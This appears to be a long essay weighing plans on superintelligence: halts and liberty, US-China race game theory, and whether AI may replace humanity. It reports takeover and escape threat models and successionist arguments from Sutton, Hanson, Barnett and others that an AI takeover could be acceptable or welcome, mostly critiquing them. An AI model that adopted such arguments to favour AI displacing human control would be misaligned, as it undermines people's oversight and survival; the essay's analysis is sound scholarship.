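The result can change on a person-affecting view that counts everyone who will exist but not people who never will. Extinction would then harm only the eight billion people alive now. If people lived to 80, a tyranny that ruled eight billion people for a thousand years would have about 100 billion victims. If each victim lost a sixth as much as a person killed by extinction, the tyranny would be about twice as bad as extinction, and the two plans would be roughly equal. So although a person-affecting view usually makes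 extinction less important, it can also make lasting tyranny the greater concern.

**Liberty as a constraint with an emergency exception.** On this view, governments may restrict basic liberties only in a grave emergency, only as far as necessary, and only while the emergency lasts. A larger total benefit is not enough to justify a restriction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, has roughly this structure. It lets governments suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but they may never suspend the ban on torture or freedom of thought.

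A 10% chance of extinction would be an emergency by any reasonable standard, so this view permits the halt. Under this view, governments could require chip registration even without an emergency, because it is ordinary business regulation. They could punish people for teaching or publishing only in an emergency, and would have to show that milder rules would fail.

They would also have to give up the power afterwards. The MIRI draft does badly on this point because either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely by refusing to lift them. A law that met this requirement would let the research ban lapse unless legislatures renewed it every few years.

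Such an expiry clause shows how this view differs from weighing liberty as one good among others. Suppose the clause cut the risk of lasting tyranny from 5% to 2% but created a 4% risk of extinction, because a country might let the ban lapse too early. The total risk would rise from 5% to 6%, so someone who thought the two disasters equally bad and simply added up the risks would reject the clause, while someone who held the constraint would still insist on it.

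The constraint's weakness is that if the clause caused extinction, nobody would be left to enjoy the liberties it protected. A defender can reply that governments have often kept emergency powers long after the danger passed, so a rule that lets them decide when an exception ends offers little protection.

**Liberty as protection against permanent tyranny.** Karl Popper thought the great merit of democracy was that people could remove bad rulers without bloodshed. If liberty matters mainly because it lets people correct mistakes, the worst outcomes are those that nobody can correct. These include extinction and lasting tyranny, but not a temporary ban on research. Someone who considers extinction and lasting tyranny equally bad would choose the halt, with its 5% risk, over building, with its 10% risk.

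The gap widens if we include the risk of a coup. Suppose building superintelligence also brings a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, and half of such coups lead to permanent rule. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, this adds 4.5 percentage points to the 10% risk that it doesn't, so the total risk of an irreversible disaster is 14.5%.

But a halt becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. If its 5% risk of tyranny applies to each thirty-year period, the total reaches 10% after about 62 years and 14.5% after about 92. A halt that lasted a century would then be worse for this person than building superintelligence now.

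Even after a thirty-year halt, people would still face the dangers of superintelligence, and they would already have taken a 5% risk of tyranny. The halt would be worthwhile only if they had used the time to reduce the remaining combined risk from misaligned AI and coups from 14.5% to below 10%.

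## Loyalty to one's country and to humanity

The United States and China, which have only about a fifth of the world's people, would run the halt in the MIRI draft. If either built a misaligned superintelligence, it would probably kill everyone in the rest of the world too. Whether a race looks worthwhile to leaders therefore depends partly on how much they care about people in other countries.

### What people owe their compatriots

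Impartialists hold that everyone's interests count equally. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if you could save only one person from a burning house, you should save a great public benefactor rather than your own mother. He asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could outweigh impartial truth. Few people accept his conclusion, but the impartial view is more attractive when applied to countries. Nobody chooses where to be born, most Americans will never meet one another, and a death in Lagos is as terrible for the person who dies as a death in Chicago.

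Impartialists need to explain why governments should look after their own citizens first. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, compares governments to lifeguards. If hundreds of people on a beach all tried to rescue one swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to give one person the job. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. On this account, a government's duty to its citizens is its share of a duty that everyone has to everyone, so wider concerns can sometimes override it. When a government can't or won't protect someone, all other governments become responsible for that person.

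The best argument for partiality is that this view leaves out the value of belonging to a country. Nothing is lost when a lifeguard moves to another beach, but someone who felt no special concern for you would not be your friend. Miller (2005) argues similarly in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that national communities are valuable in themselves, that they make democracy and social justice possible, and that special obligations help hold them together. But he says a nation must still respect foreigners' human rights, which includes not harming them, and must deal with them fairly.

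The two views therefore disagree more about whom to help than about whom one may harm. Goodin points out that governments sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own people. A government may let factory fumes damage its citizens' property, but not the property of people across the border. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but under international law that cap would not have applied to Canadians harmed by a meltdown in Detroit.

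Building superintelligence looks more like sending fumes across a border than like failing to send aid. Someone who shares Miller's view therefore has a strong objection to a race, unless the race is self-defence. Many people think a country under threat may expose bystanders to some risk, though probably not a 10% risk of death.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two equally large countries have agreed not to build superintelligence, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement or race. Both governments believe the following:

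- If a country wins safely, its own people gain 10 and the losing country's people lose 5, compared with today's world.
- A catastrophe costs each country's people 100.
- The risk of catastrophe is 5% if one country races alone and 6% if both do.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

A country that races alone can expect +4.5 for its own people (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). The table gives the expected result for our people first, then for theirs.

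| | They keep the agreement | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We keep the agreement | 0, 0 | −9.75, +4.5 |
| We race | +4.5, −9.75 | −3.65, −3.65 |

Let f be the weight our government gives to foreigners. Its score for each outcome is our people's result plus f times theirs.

| | Foreigners count fully (f = 1) | Count half (f = 0.5) | Count for nothing (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
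| Only we race | −5.25 | −0.38 | +4.5 |
| Only they race | −5.25 | −7.5 | −9.75 |
| Both race | −7.3 | −5.48 | −3.65 |
| **Best choice if they keep it** | **Keep** | **Keep** | **Race** |
| **Best choice if they race** | **Keep** | **Race** | **Race** |

Governments with the same beliefs but different levels of loyalty to their own country face different situations. A government that ignores foreigners is in a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by racing whatever the other side does, although two such governments would both be better off if neither raced. A government that gives foreigners half the weight of its own citizens is in a trust dilemma, where it wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other side to do the same. A government that counts everyone equally never races, because the total benefit is the same whoever wins and a second racer only adds danger.

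The risk at which a government would stop wanting to break an agreement that the other side was keeping is

p = (10 − 5f) / (110 + 95f)

The threshold below which a government would race is 9.1% if it ignores foreigners, 4.8% if it gives them half the weight of its own citizens, and 2.4% if it gives them equal weight.

Even a pure nationalist often has reason to want a verified agreement. If each side can quickly see what the other is doing, neither can race alone for long, so the choice is between both keeping the agreement and both racing. A nationalist with an even chance of winning prefers the agreement whenever the risk of catastrophe in a two-way race is above about 2.4%. A nationalist who is 90% sure of winning prefers it only above 7.8%, and would refuse it at the 6% risk in this example. Above 9.1%, even a nationalist certain to win would not want to race, because a catastrophe would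 kill compatriots too.

About 96% of people are not American, so counting each foreigner as half an American would still give foreigners more than eleven times the total weight of Americans. An American leader who expected a catastrophe to kill everyone would have to discount foreigners very heavily before American deaths dominated the decision.

Some models of the race give a rival's success a negative weight. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's score is its own AI capility minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's, so pausing unilaterally always makes a country worse off. If a government valued lives this way and gave foreigners a weight of −1, the deaths of everyone in two equally populous countries would score the same as today's world. Almost nobody would accept that result, so a sensible government must care about more than staying ahead.

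### Agreements between selfish governments

Several researchers have asked whether governments that care only about themselves could agree to hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to succeed a benefit A and the other a smaller benefit B. If one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a probability x of getting there first, and both pay a cost c for the added danger. Racing is always the better choice when

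(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise, mutual caution is stable as long as each side expects it from the other.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas make a joint pause stable when losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When losing control is about nine times as bad, the formulas imply that each country should pause even if the other races.

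The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion more simply. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable when the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country whose rival is keeping the agreement is not about to lose. Fear of losing is therefore a reason to check whether the rival is complying, but not to break an agreement the rival is keeping.

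### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing is self-defeating. They accept its two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

Racing risks war, because if an American project would soon leave China defenceless, China has reason to attack the data centres first. Keeping the research from Chinese spies would protect the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the Americans would not have the spare months for safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped for.

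Another danger is that the project could lose control of its AI system. The system could overpower every army and every other AI system only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to make it safe. Its military strength would also make it more dangerous if it escaped. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system might use it for a coup and end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

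The argument about control is the most convincing of the three, because the speed that makes a small lead decisive also makes mistakes harder to catch. The argument about war is less certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add, however, that governments might take that risk if they saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

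Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and that imperfect verification would be enough. In their example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will also show restraint is more than 11%. But these numbers are only illustrative. In the earlier example, where foreigners count half as much as citizens, a government would need to be about 84% sure that the other side would show restraint. How good verification must be therefore depends on how much worse a race is than an agreement, which supporters of racing dispute.

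Their conclusion also depends on their assumption that states seek security rather than dominance. A government that valued dominance for its own sake could understand all three dangers and still race if it thought it would probably win.

They admit that a government concerned only with its own country's survival might take a large risk with everyone's. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. American leaders will go ahead if they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. If a Chinese superintelligence would certainly lead to domination, they should go ahead as long as they consider domination more than half as bad as extinction.

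When scientists wondered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might instead revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Two equally loyal Americans could disagree about this, because they could differ on how bad it would be to live under foreign rule. But someone who cares about foreigners has an extra reason to side with Compton, since people in Kenya or Brazil would die in the catastrophe and might gain nothing from American independence.

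### What "we must beat China" can mean

An American who says that the United States must beat China may mean any of three things:

- **Our people matter more.** The United States should win even if a Chinese victory would be better for the world as a whole.
- **Our system is better for everyone.** People everywhere, including in China, would live better if a democracy led.
- **A rival's lead would endanger us.** China could use its advantage to attack or coerce the United States.

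Only the claim that Americans matter more is purely a matter of loyalty. The claim about political systems combines a forecast with a judgement about the value of democracy. Someone who holds it should be almost as happy for another democracy to win, and should stop supporting the United States if it became a dictatorship. The claim about danger is mainly a forecast.

People who count everyone equally can therefore support racing too. Suppose a safe American victory would bring a gain of 10 to the people of each country, with everything else as in the earlier example. An American government that counted foreigners fully would now expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200, or +9, from racing alone. It would race at any risk below 9.1%, just like the government that ignored foreigners. A Chinese government that believed the same about its own system would race as well, so the two could end up in a dangerous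 race even if neither was nationalist.

Leading advocates of racing mostly rely on the claims about danger and political systems. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it, and they note that advocates justify American leadership by America's liberal and democratic character. Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, warns that China could "militarily dominate democracies". He also expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that would endanger everyone and that American companies are working to prevent.

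In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish the argument that racing serves the national interest from the argument that an American victory would be morally better. They quote a warning from Andreessen's investment firm that China sees AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control". This warning relies on concern for people in China, so it should move an impartialist more than a nationalist. Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", fits both arguments. Some people may also present loyalty to their country as concern for the world because it sounds more respectable.

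### How well advocates show the danger

Bauschard complains that Amodei's argument about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He wants to know which abilities China would lead in, for how long, and whether the United States could defend against them. A better score on a mathematics test would matter little compared with being able to disable American weapons in a way the United States could not counter.

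Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or behave as though it were racing to superintelligence. Governments have not imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance.

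Roussel and colleagues mention some evidence on the other side: Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is Alibaba's plan, not the Chinese government's, but the government could take over the project if it succeeded.

The best reply to these critics is that nobody has to prove a disaster before guarding against it. Supporters of racing can say this about permanent Chinese domination, just as supporters of a halt say it about extinction. This is fair, but it supports defences, better security and a serious attempt at an agreement more clearly than it supports a race. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs competitive drones and cyber defences. He also cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage, so racing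 could cause the conflict Americans fear.

### Views from outside the United States

Chinese official proposals use the language of common humanity. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization when the plan came out. Countries founded the organisation on 17 July 2026, and China published another plan that day, which Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) interprets as the organisation's to-do list.

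These proposals are closer to a diffusion plan than to a halt. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the July plan covers data, computing power, industry, training, standards and ethics, and calls for wider access to data and computing. The areas it lists do not include stopping superintelligence. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* reports that a separate Chinese plan on AI ethics encourages countries to develop their own approaches to governance. An impartialist might welcome the sharing but worry that differing national rules would not prevent a catastrophe that crosses borders.

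Foreigners have as much reason to question China's motives as America's. American export controls deny China the best chips, so it benefits from calling AI a public good, and sharing technology wins it allies. But China's proposals are evidence that it does not refuse all cooperation. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping wants "international consensus" to guide AI, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that he has mentioned the risk of losing control. It is still unknown whether he would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres.

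Governments without frontier AI have expressed concern about both safety and development. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia were among the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses on using AI for development. A government can hold both positions, which could lead it to oppose a reckless race as well as a halt that kept useful AI from its people.

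Loyalty to one's own country leads to a different conclusion for a Kenyan than for an American. Suppose a safe victory by either superpower would bring Kenyans a gain of 2, on the scale where catastrophe is a loss of 100. At a 6% risk of catastrophe, the race would bring them an expected loss of about 4, so a Kenyan nationalist should oppose it. If AI-made medicines and wealth raised the gain from a safe victory to 10, Kenyans would have an expected gain of about 3. The same nationalist might then support building superintelligence, but would still have no reason to care which superpower won.

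No Kenyan government could protect its citizens from a misaligned superintelligence built in California or Shanghai. On Goodin's account, that responsibility then passes to the governments that can protect them, so American and Chinese leaders have a duty to Kenyans even if each government's first job is to look after its own people.

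## Whether AI may take humanity's place

Someone who cares as much about a stranger in Lagos as about a neighbour still has to decide whether AI systems count too. If they do, a future that AI systems ran for their own benefit might be a good one, even if humans had lost power or died out. People who have thought about AI succession tend to take one of four attitudes:

- It would be a catastrophe, whatever the AI systems were like.
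- It would be acceptable if the successors were conscious and lived well.
- It would be acceptable if humans agreed to it and the successors looked after them.
- It would be welcome, as the next stage of evolution.

Some people want both consciousness and consent, and some seem to change their attitude from one interview to the next.

### Arguments for letting AI take over

Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), thinks AI systems, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over. He gave four reasons in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. No government or consensus decides how the whole world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

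These are all predictions, and a halt agreement is meant to make the one about consensus false. Sutton accepts that succession could be bad even if it is inevitable. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He sees a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds designed by other minds. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

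Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he has gone further elsewhere. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes him asking whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems refused to cooperate and killed everyone.

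Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he suggests, people should let it. On this argument, replacing humanity with an AI that has no experiences would be a disaster, because the flame would go out. Faggella titled a podcast episode with the astronomer Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

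Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, sets less demanding conditions for AI to take humanity's place. Verdon trusts the universe's tendency to produce more intelligent systems and wants people to assist it, even if doing so harms humanity. But a tendency in nature is not a reason to assist it, since the universe also tends to destroy planets.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, bases his argument on kinship, calling future AI systems "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes how people and their descendants behave, and says culture has done most of this shaping for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, which AI systems would pass on to the systems they build.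 Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case their descendants in space outnumber the people at home.

Hanson adds in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that even without AI, future humans will probably have values that seem strange today, and will push older generations out of power, perhaps violently. He thinks the main reason people fear AI more than future humans is that they are partial to their own group. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and points out that it works only if AI systems are no more likely than future humans to murder everyone or make the future worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so much of their dispute with Hanson is factual. If they are right, calling the AI systems descendants hardly helps, since parents needn't let their children kill them.

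Hanson also says natural selection favours people who support their descendants, however strange those descendants are. This is a weak moral argument, because couples who choose not to have children also go against what natural selection favours, and few people think they are doing anything wrong.

### Barnett's argument about delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, disputes the argument that, because extinction would destroy an enormous future, even a tiny cut in existential risk justifies a long delay. He does not want AI to wipe out humanity, which he says would be terrible for everyone alive.

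1. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave the universe without any civilisation. If AI systems took over, they could go on to build one, perhaps across many galaxies.
2. From an impartial point of view, a happy life is worth as much in a machine as in a human body.
3. So if the AI systems' lives were about as good as human lives would have been, a takeover would be a tragedy for eight billion people but would not waste the long future.
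4. The case for delay then rests mostly on people alive now, who might die in a takeover but might also die while waiting for AI-made medicine.
5. Anyone who still thinks a tiny cut in the risk is worth almost any delay must care about the human species as such.

Barnett illustrates the trade-off for living people with a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of AI killing everyone from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8% of the world's population, would die during the pause, while the lower risk would save 1% on average. This comparison assumes that AI would otherwise have saved all 680 million, starting almost immediately, which is very optimistic.

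He says that people seldom make an impartial case for delay, though he doesn't say that it is impossible. To make it, they would have to show that AI systems would probably lack consciousness, suffer, or do less good than humans.

The argument needs AI lives to be worth almost exactly as much as human ones, or more. Let s be the value of a future under AI control as a share of its value under human control. A takeover then loses 1 − s of the future's value, and Bostrom's rule for when a delay is worthwhile becomes

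D < Δp × (1 − s) × T

As before, D is the length of the delay, Δp the reduction in risk, and T how long the future could last. If T is a billion years and the delay cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is:

| Value of the AI future (s) | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.25 | 7.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years |
| 0.999999 | 10 years |
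| 1 | None |

Even if an AI civilisation were 90% as valuable as a human one (s = 0.9), the impersonal view would still support any halt proposed so far, as long as it made AI safer. Barnett's better reply is that nobody knows whether s is above or below 1, since AI systems might be kinder and happier than people. If s averages 1, this argument gives no reason to wait, and if it averages more, a takeover would make the long future better. The correct plan would then depend on a wild guess about s, which seems a good reason not to let this calculation settle the matter.

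Some opponents of delay base their case only in small part on the value of AI lives. In an online discussion, one of them gave rough scores to four outcomes: 100 for aligned AI built tomorrow, 50 for aligned AI in a century, 15 for unaligned AI tomorrow and 25 for unaligned AI in a century. With these scores, building now is better than a century's delay that removes all the risk, as long as the risk of building unaligned AI now is below 59%. If unaligned AI built tomorrow scored zero instead of 15, the threshold would still be 50%. The result depends mainly on the low score for aligned AI in a century, which the person explained by concern for people, communities and values that will largely be gone by then.

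### Would the successors have experiences?

If AI systems felt nothing, no one in their civilisation would enjoy anything, and s would be close to zero. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on what a system computes, in which case a machine could have it. Others think it needs a living body. Someone who gave each view a 50% chance, and thought conscious AI lives would be as good as human ones, would put the average value of s at 0.5. The table shows that this barely changes the case for delay.

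Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that unaligned AI should be compared with aligned AI. People who kept control might also fill the galaxy with machines, and he sees no clear reason why those machines would be more conscious than machines that had escaped control. This is a good point if most future minds will be artificial either way. But if machines can't be conscious at all, a future run by humans would at least contain conscious humans.

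Consciousness may not be enough either. A guest interviewed by Qureshi and Wiblin describes an imaginary creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no thoughts or emotions, and the guest doubts that what happens to it matters morally. A galaxy full of such creatures would contain consciousness but almost nothing of value, so Faggella's torch needs to include more than bare awareness.

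People may also find it hard to tell which systems qualify. Jan Kulveit warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. Their ability to persuade people is not evidence that they feel anything.

### Would their values be any good?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, separates two easily confused questions in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, an essay that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* dates to 2018. The first is whether an AI deserves kindness, and the second is whether the world would be better if it got what it wanted. People can owe kindness to a conscious AI and still have good reason not to put it in charge.

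Christiano thinks people are too quick to compare AI systems to children. Companies build these systems to do profitable work, so it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Hanson is less troubled by this. Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that when the AI researcher Katja Grace worried in a debate that AI systems might just want profit, Hanson answered that people already want it too. But people want profit partly so that they can feed their families or buy a boat, and an AI that wanted only profit would have no such use for it.

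Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AI in general is worth about 0.25, though he thought further reflection could move his estimate to zero or above 0.9.

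Christiano thinks some unaligned AI systems would qualify as successors to humanity. If a computer simulation of evolution produced a civilisation much as nature produced ours, he argues, humans would have little reason to think its members less decent than themselves, and the golden rule might favour giving them a chance. He treats creating such a successor as a possible backup if alignment proves too hard. He would still much prefer aligned AI, because people could then study whether to hand over control and do so later if they wanted to, whereas they could not reverse a handover already made.

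That is a strong argument for waiting, even for someone who expects AI to inherit the world eventually. Barnett doubts that people would use the time well. They might train AI to protect existing institutions and prejudices, and the powers needed to enforce a pause might outlast it. Forethought similarly worries that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. It argues that if people hand over control, they should choose AI systems that think carefully about ethics and can change their minds. This would be a reason to do different research during a pause, but building AI sooner would not make such systems more likely.

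### Consent and attachment to humanity

Even if AI successors were conscious, happy and wise, they would have no right to kill the people already here, just as a charming family has no right to throw another family out of its house. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so AI could replace humanity only by force or trickery.

Someone who accepts succession with consent can agree with all of this and imagine a slower process. Over several centuries, people might have fewer children, merge with machines or choose to give AI systems more authority, while those systems kept everyone comfortable. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar allowance for gradual changes to humanity, provided each generation approves of the next and there is no particular moment when one replaces another.

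Kulveit would still object, because he thinks people today have no moral right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come later. If he is right, even a unanimous vote would not be enough. But a permanent decision not to hand over power would also bind later generations. His objection is strongest against irreversible handovers, and it leaves room for giving AI systems power for a limited time.

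Other critics defend preferring humans simply because they are human. *Why I am not a successionist* compares this preference to love for one's family. Its author would not let anyone kill a relative to replace them with someone smarter and kinder, and sees nothing irrational in that. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans, and thought "Which side are you on?" would be a reasonable question to ask a human who agreed with them.

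People who give this reply concede Barnett's main point, that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for humans, but deny that the preference is a prejudice. Barnett accepts love for particular living people, but concern for the species seems to him more like nationalism that puts the nation above its citizens. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he asks for a specific ethical reason to treat AI differently from a human child, other than that it isn't human.

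To test how much people care about the species, he imagines two futures. In one, everybody enjoys a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everybody suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He suspects most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but that would show only that they don't value the species above everything else. A more revealing choice would include the same hundred happy years in both futures and differ only in whether humans or aliens come afterwards. Many people would surely choose humans, and they would have a reason to resist AI succession even with s at 1.

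### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit also tries to explain why the idea of succession appeals to people, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Many also dread becoming obsolete or ending up on the wrong side of history. The idea of succession eases these worries by letting them see themselves as heroes and the end of humanity as progress.

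Kulveit thinks people build the idea that AI may take humanity's place from familiar parts. One is contempt for humans as violent apes. Another is the campaign against racism and cruelty to animals, which makes favouring humans over machines sound bigoted. A third is the claim that the change is inevitable. He quotes Barnett and his co-founders as saying that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. He expects the ideas to spread further as AI systems learn to argue for their own rights.

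This psychological explanation is plausible for people who work on AI, but it can't show that they are wrong. Hanson offers one for the other side, that people fear AI because it is so unlike them, and he could be right about that even if AI were extremely dangerous. Kulveit's more useful warning is that people defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for whatever successor companies build first.

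### How common each attitude is

Polls about AI usually measure how worried people are, which is weak evidence of whether they would accept AI taking humanity's place. Someone who feared dying in a takeover might still be content for conscious machines to inherit the Earth in a thousand years. Hanson, for example, cites a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Barnett takes a Twitter poll he ran as a sign that many effective altruists picture unaligned AI as a mindless maker of paperclips, but the respondents were not a representative sample.

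Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025. One researcher from a major AI company said he would be fine with humans dying out, because AI systems had learned from human writing. A former congressman wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Vox calls successionism influential but says the average person would find it repugnant. Attendance is better evidence of interest in successionism than of support for it.

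### The same odds, different plans

Suppose everyone agrees that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of ending in an AI takeover that kills most people. A thirty-year delay would cut that risk to 5% but lose a tenth of the gain from success. Success with humans in charge scores +1, and a permanent ban, which keeps today's world, scores 0.

Suppose people score an AI takeover by their values. Someone who sees it as a catastrophe gives it −10, and someone who welcomes it gives it +1. Someone who cares whether the AI successors are conscious and happy gives it +1 if they are and −10 if they aren't. Someone who requires consent gives a violent takeover −10 however happy the AI systems are. Suppose also that everyone agrees the chance of conscious and happy successors is 50% now and would be 90% after thirty years of research.

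| Attitude to succession | Build now | Delay | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −1.2 | **+0.36** | 0 |
| Acceptable if conscious and happy | −0.1 | **+0.85** | 0 |
| Acceptable with consent and care | −1.2 | **+0.36** | 0 |
| Welcome | **+1.0** | +0.91 | 0 |

Only someone who welcomes an AI takeover would build now. That person would also have no reason to care whether America or China built advanced AI first, and might favour letting AI spread. Hanson, who doubts that a takeover is near, opposes strong regulation for now but accepts some modest measures, such as making developers liable if an AI improves itself beyond their control.

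Someone who judges takeover much more harshly would choose a permanent ban. Ana gives takeover a weight of −99, so the delay scores about −4.1 and she would choose the ban. The preferred option changes from the delay to the ban at a weight of about −17.

People who choose the delay would want different things from it. Someone who sees succession as a catastrophe would use the time to work on keeping humans in control, and might reject the ending of Plan A, in which aligned AI systems get the final say over nuclear weapons. Someone who cares about the successors' lives would fund research on machine consciousness. Someone who requires consent might accept Plan A's ending after a fair vote, but would never accept a takeover. If Sutton means what he told Patel about voluntary change, he belongs in this last group, and at these odds he should want the delay too.

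## How much of the gap remains when beliefs are held fixed

In that example everyone agreed on the odds, so only values could separate them. People who publish real plans also disagree about the odds. Two research teams have studied why people disagree about AI risk, one by analysing podcast interviews and the other by having forecasters argue for two months. Both found that people disagreed mainly about how the world works and what will happen. That is good evidence about why people disagree on the danger, but it doesn't explain why they choose different plans.

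### What podcast guests disagree about

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, three business-school researchers, studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, where scientists and technology executives typically talk for two or three hours. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* covers nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into five types:

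- factual, such as "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs";
- forecasts, such as "superintelligence will arrive gradually";
- causal, such as "well-behaved AI systems can stop rogue ones";
- evaluative, such as "human company is better than a machine's";
- definitional, such as what counts as a genuine relationship.

Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

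On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Most of these speakers had never debated each other. The models classified the conclusions as contradictory in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, and searched for the premises on which each pair disagreed. A disagreement counted as a root if it would remain after the pair's other disagreements were settled.

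| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
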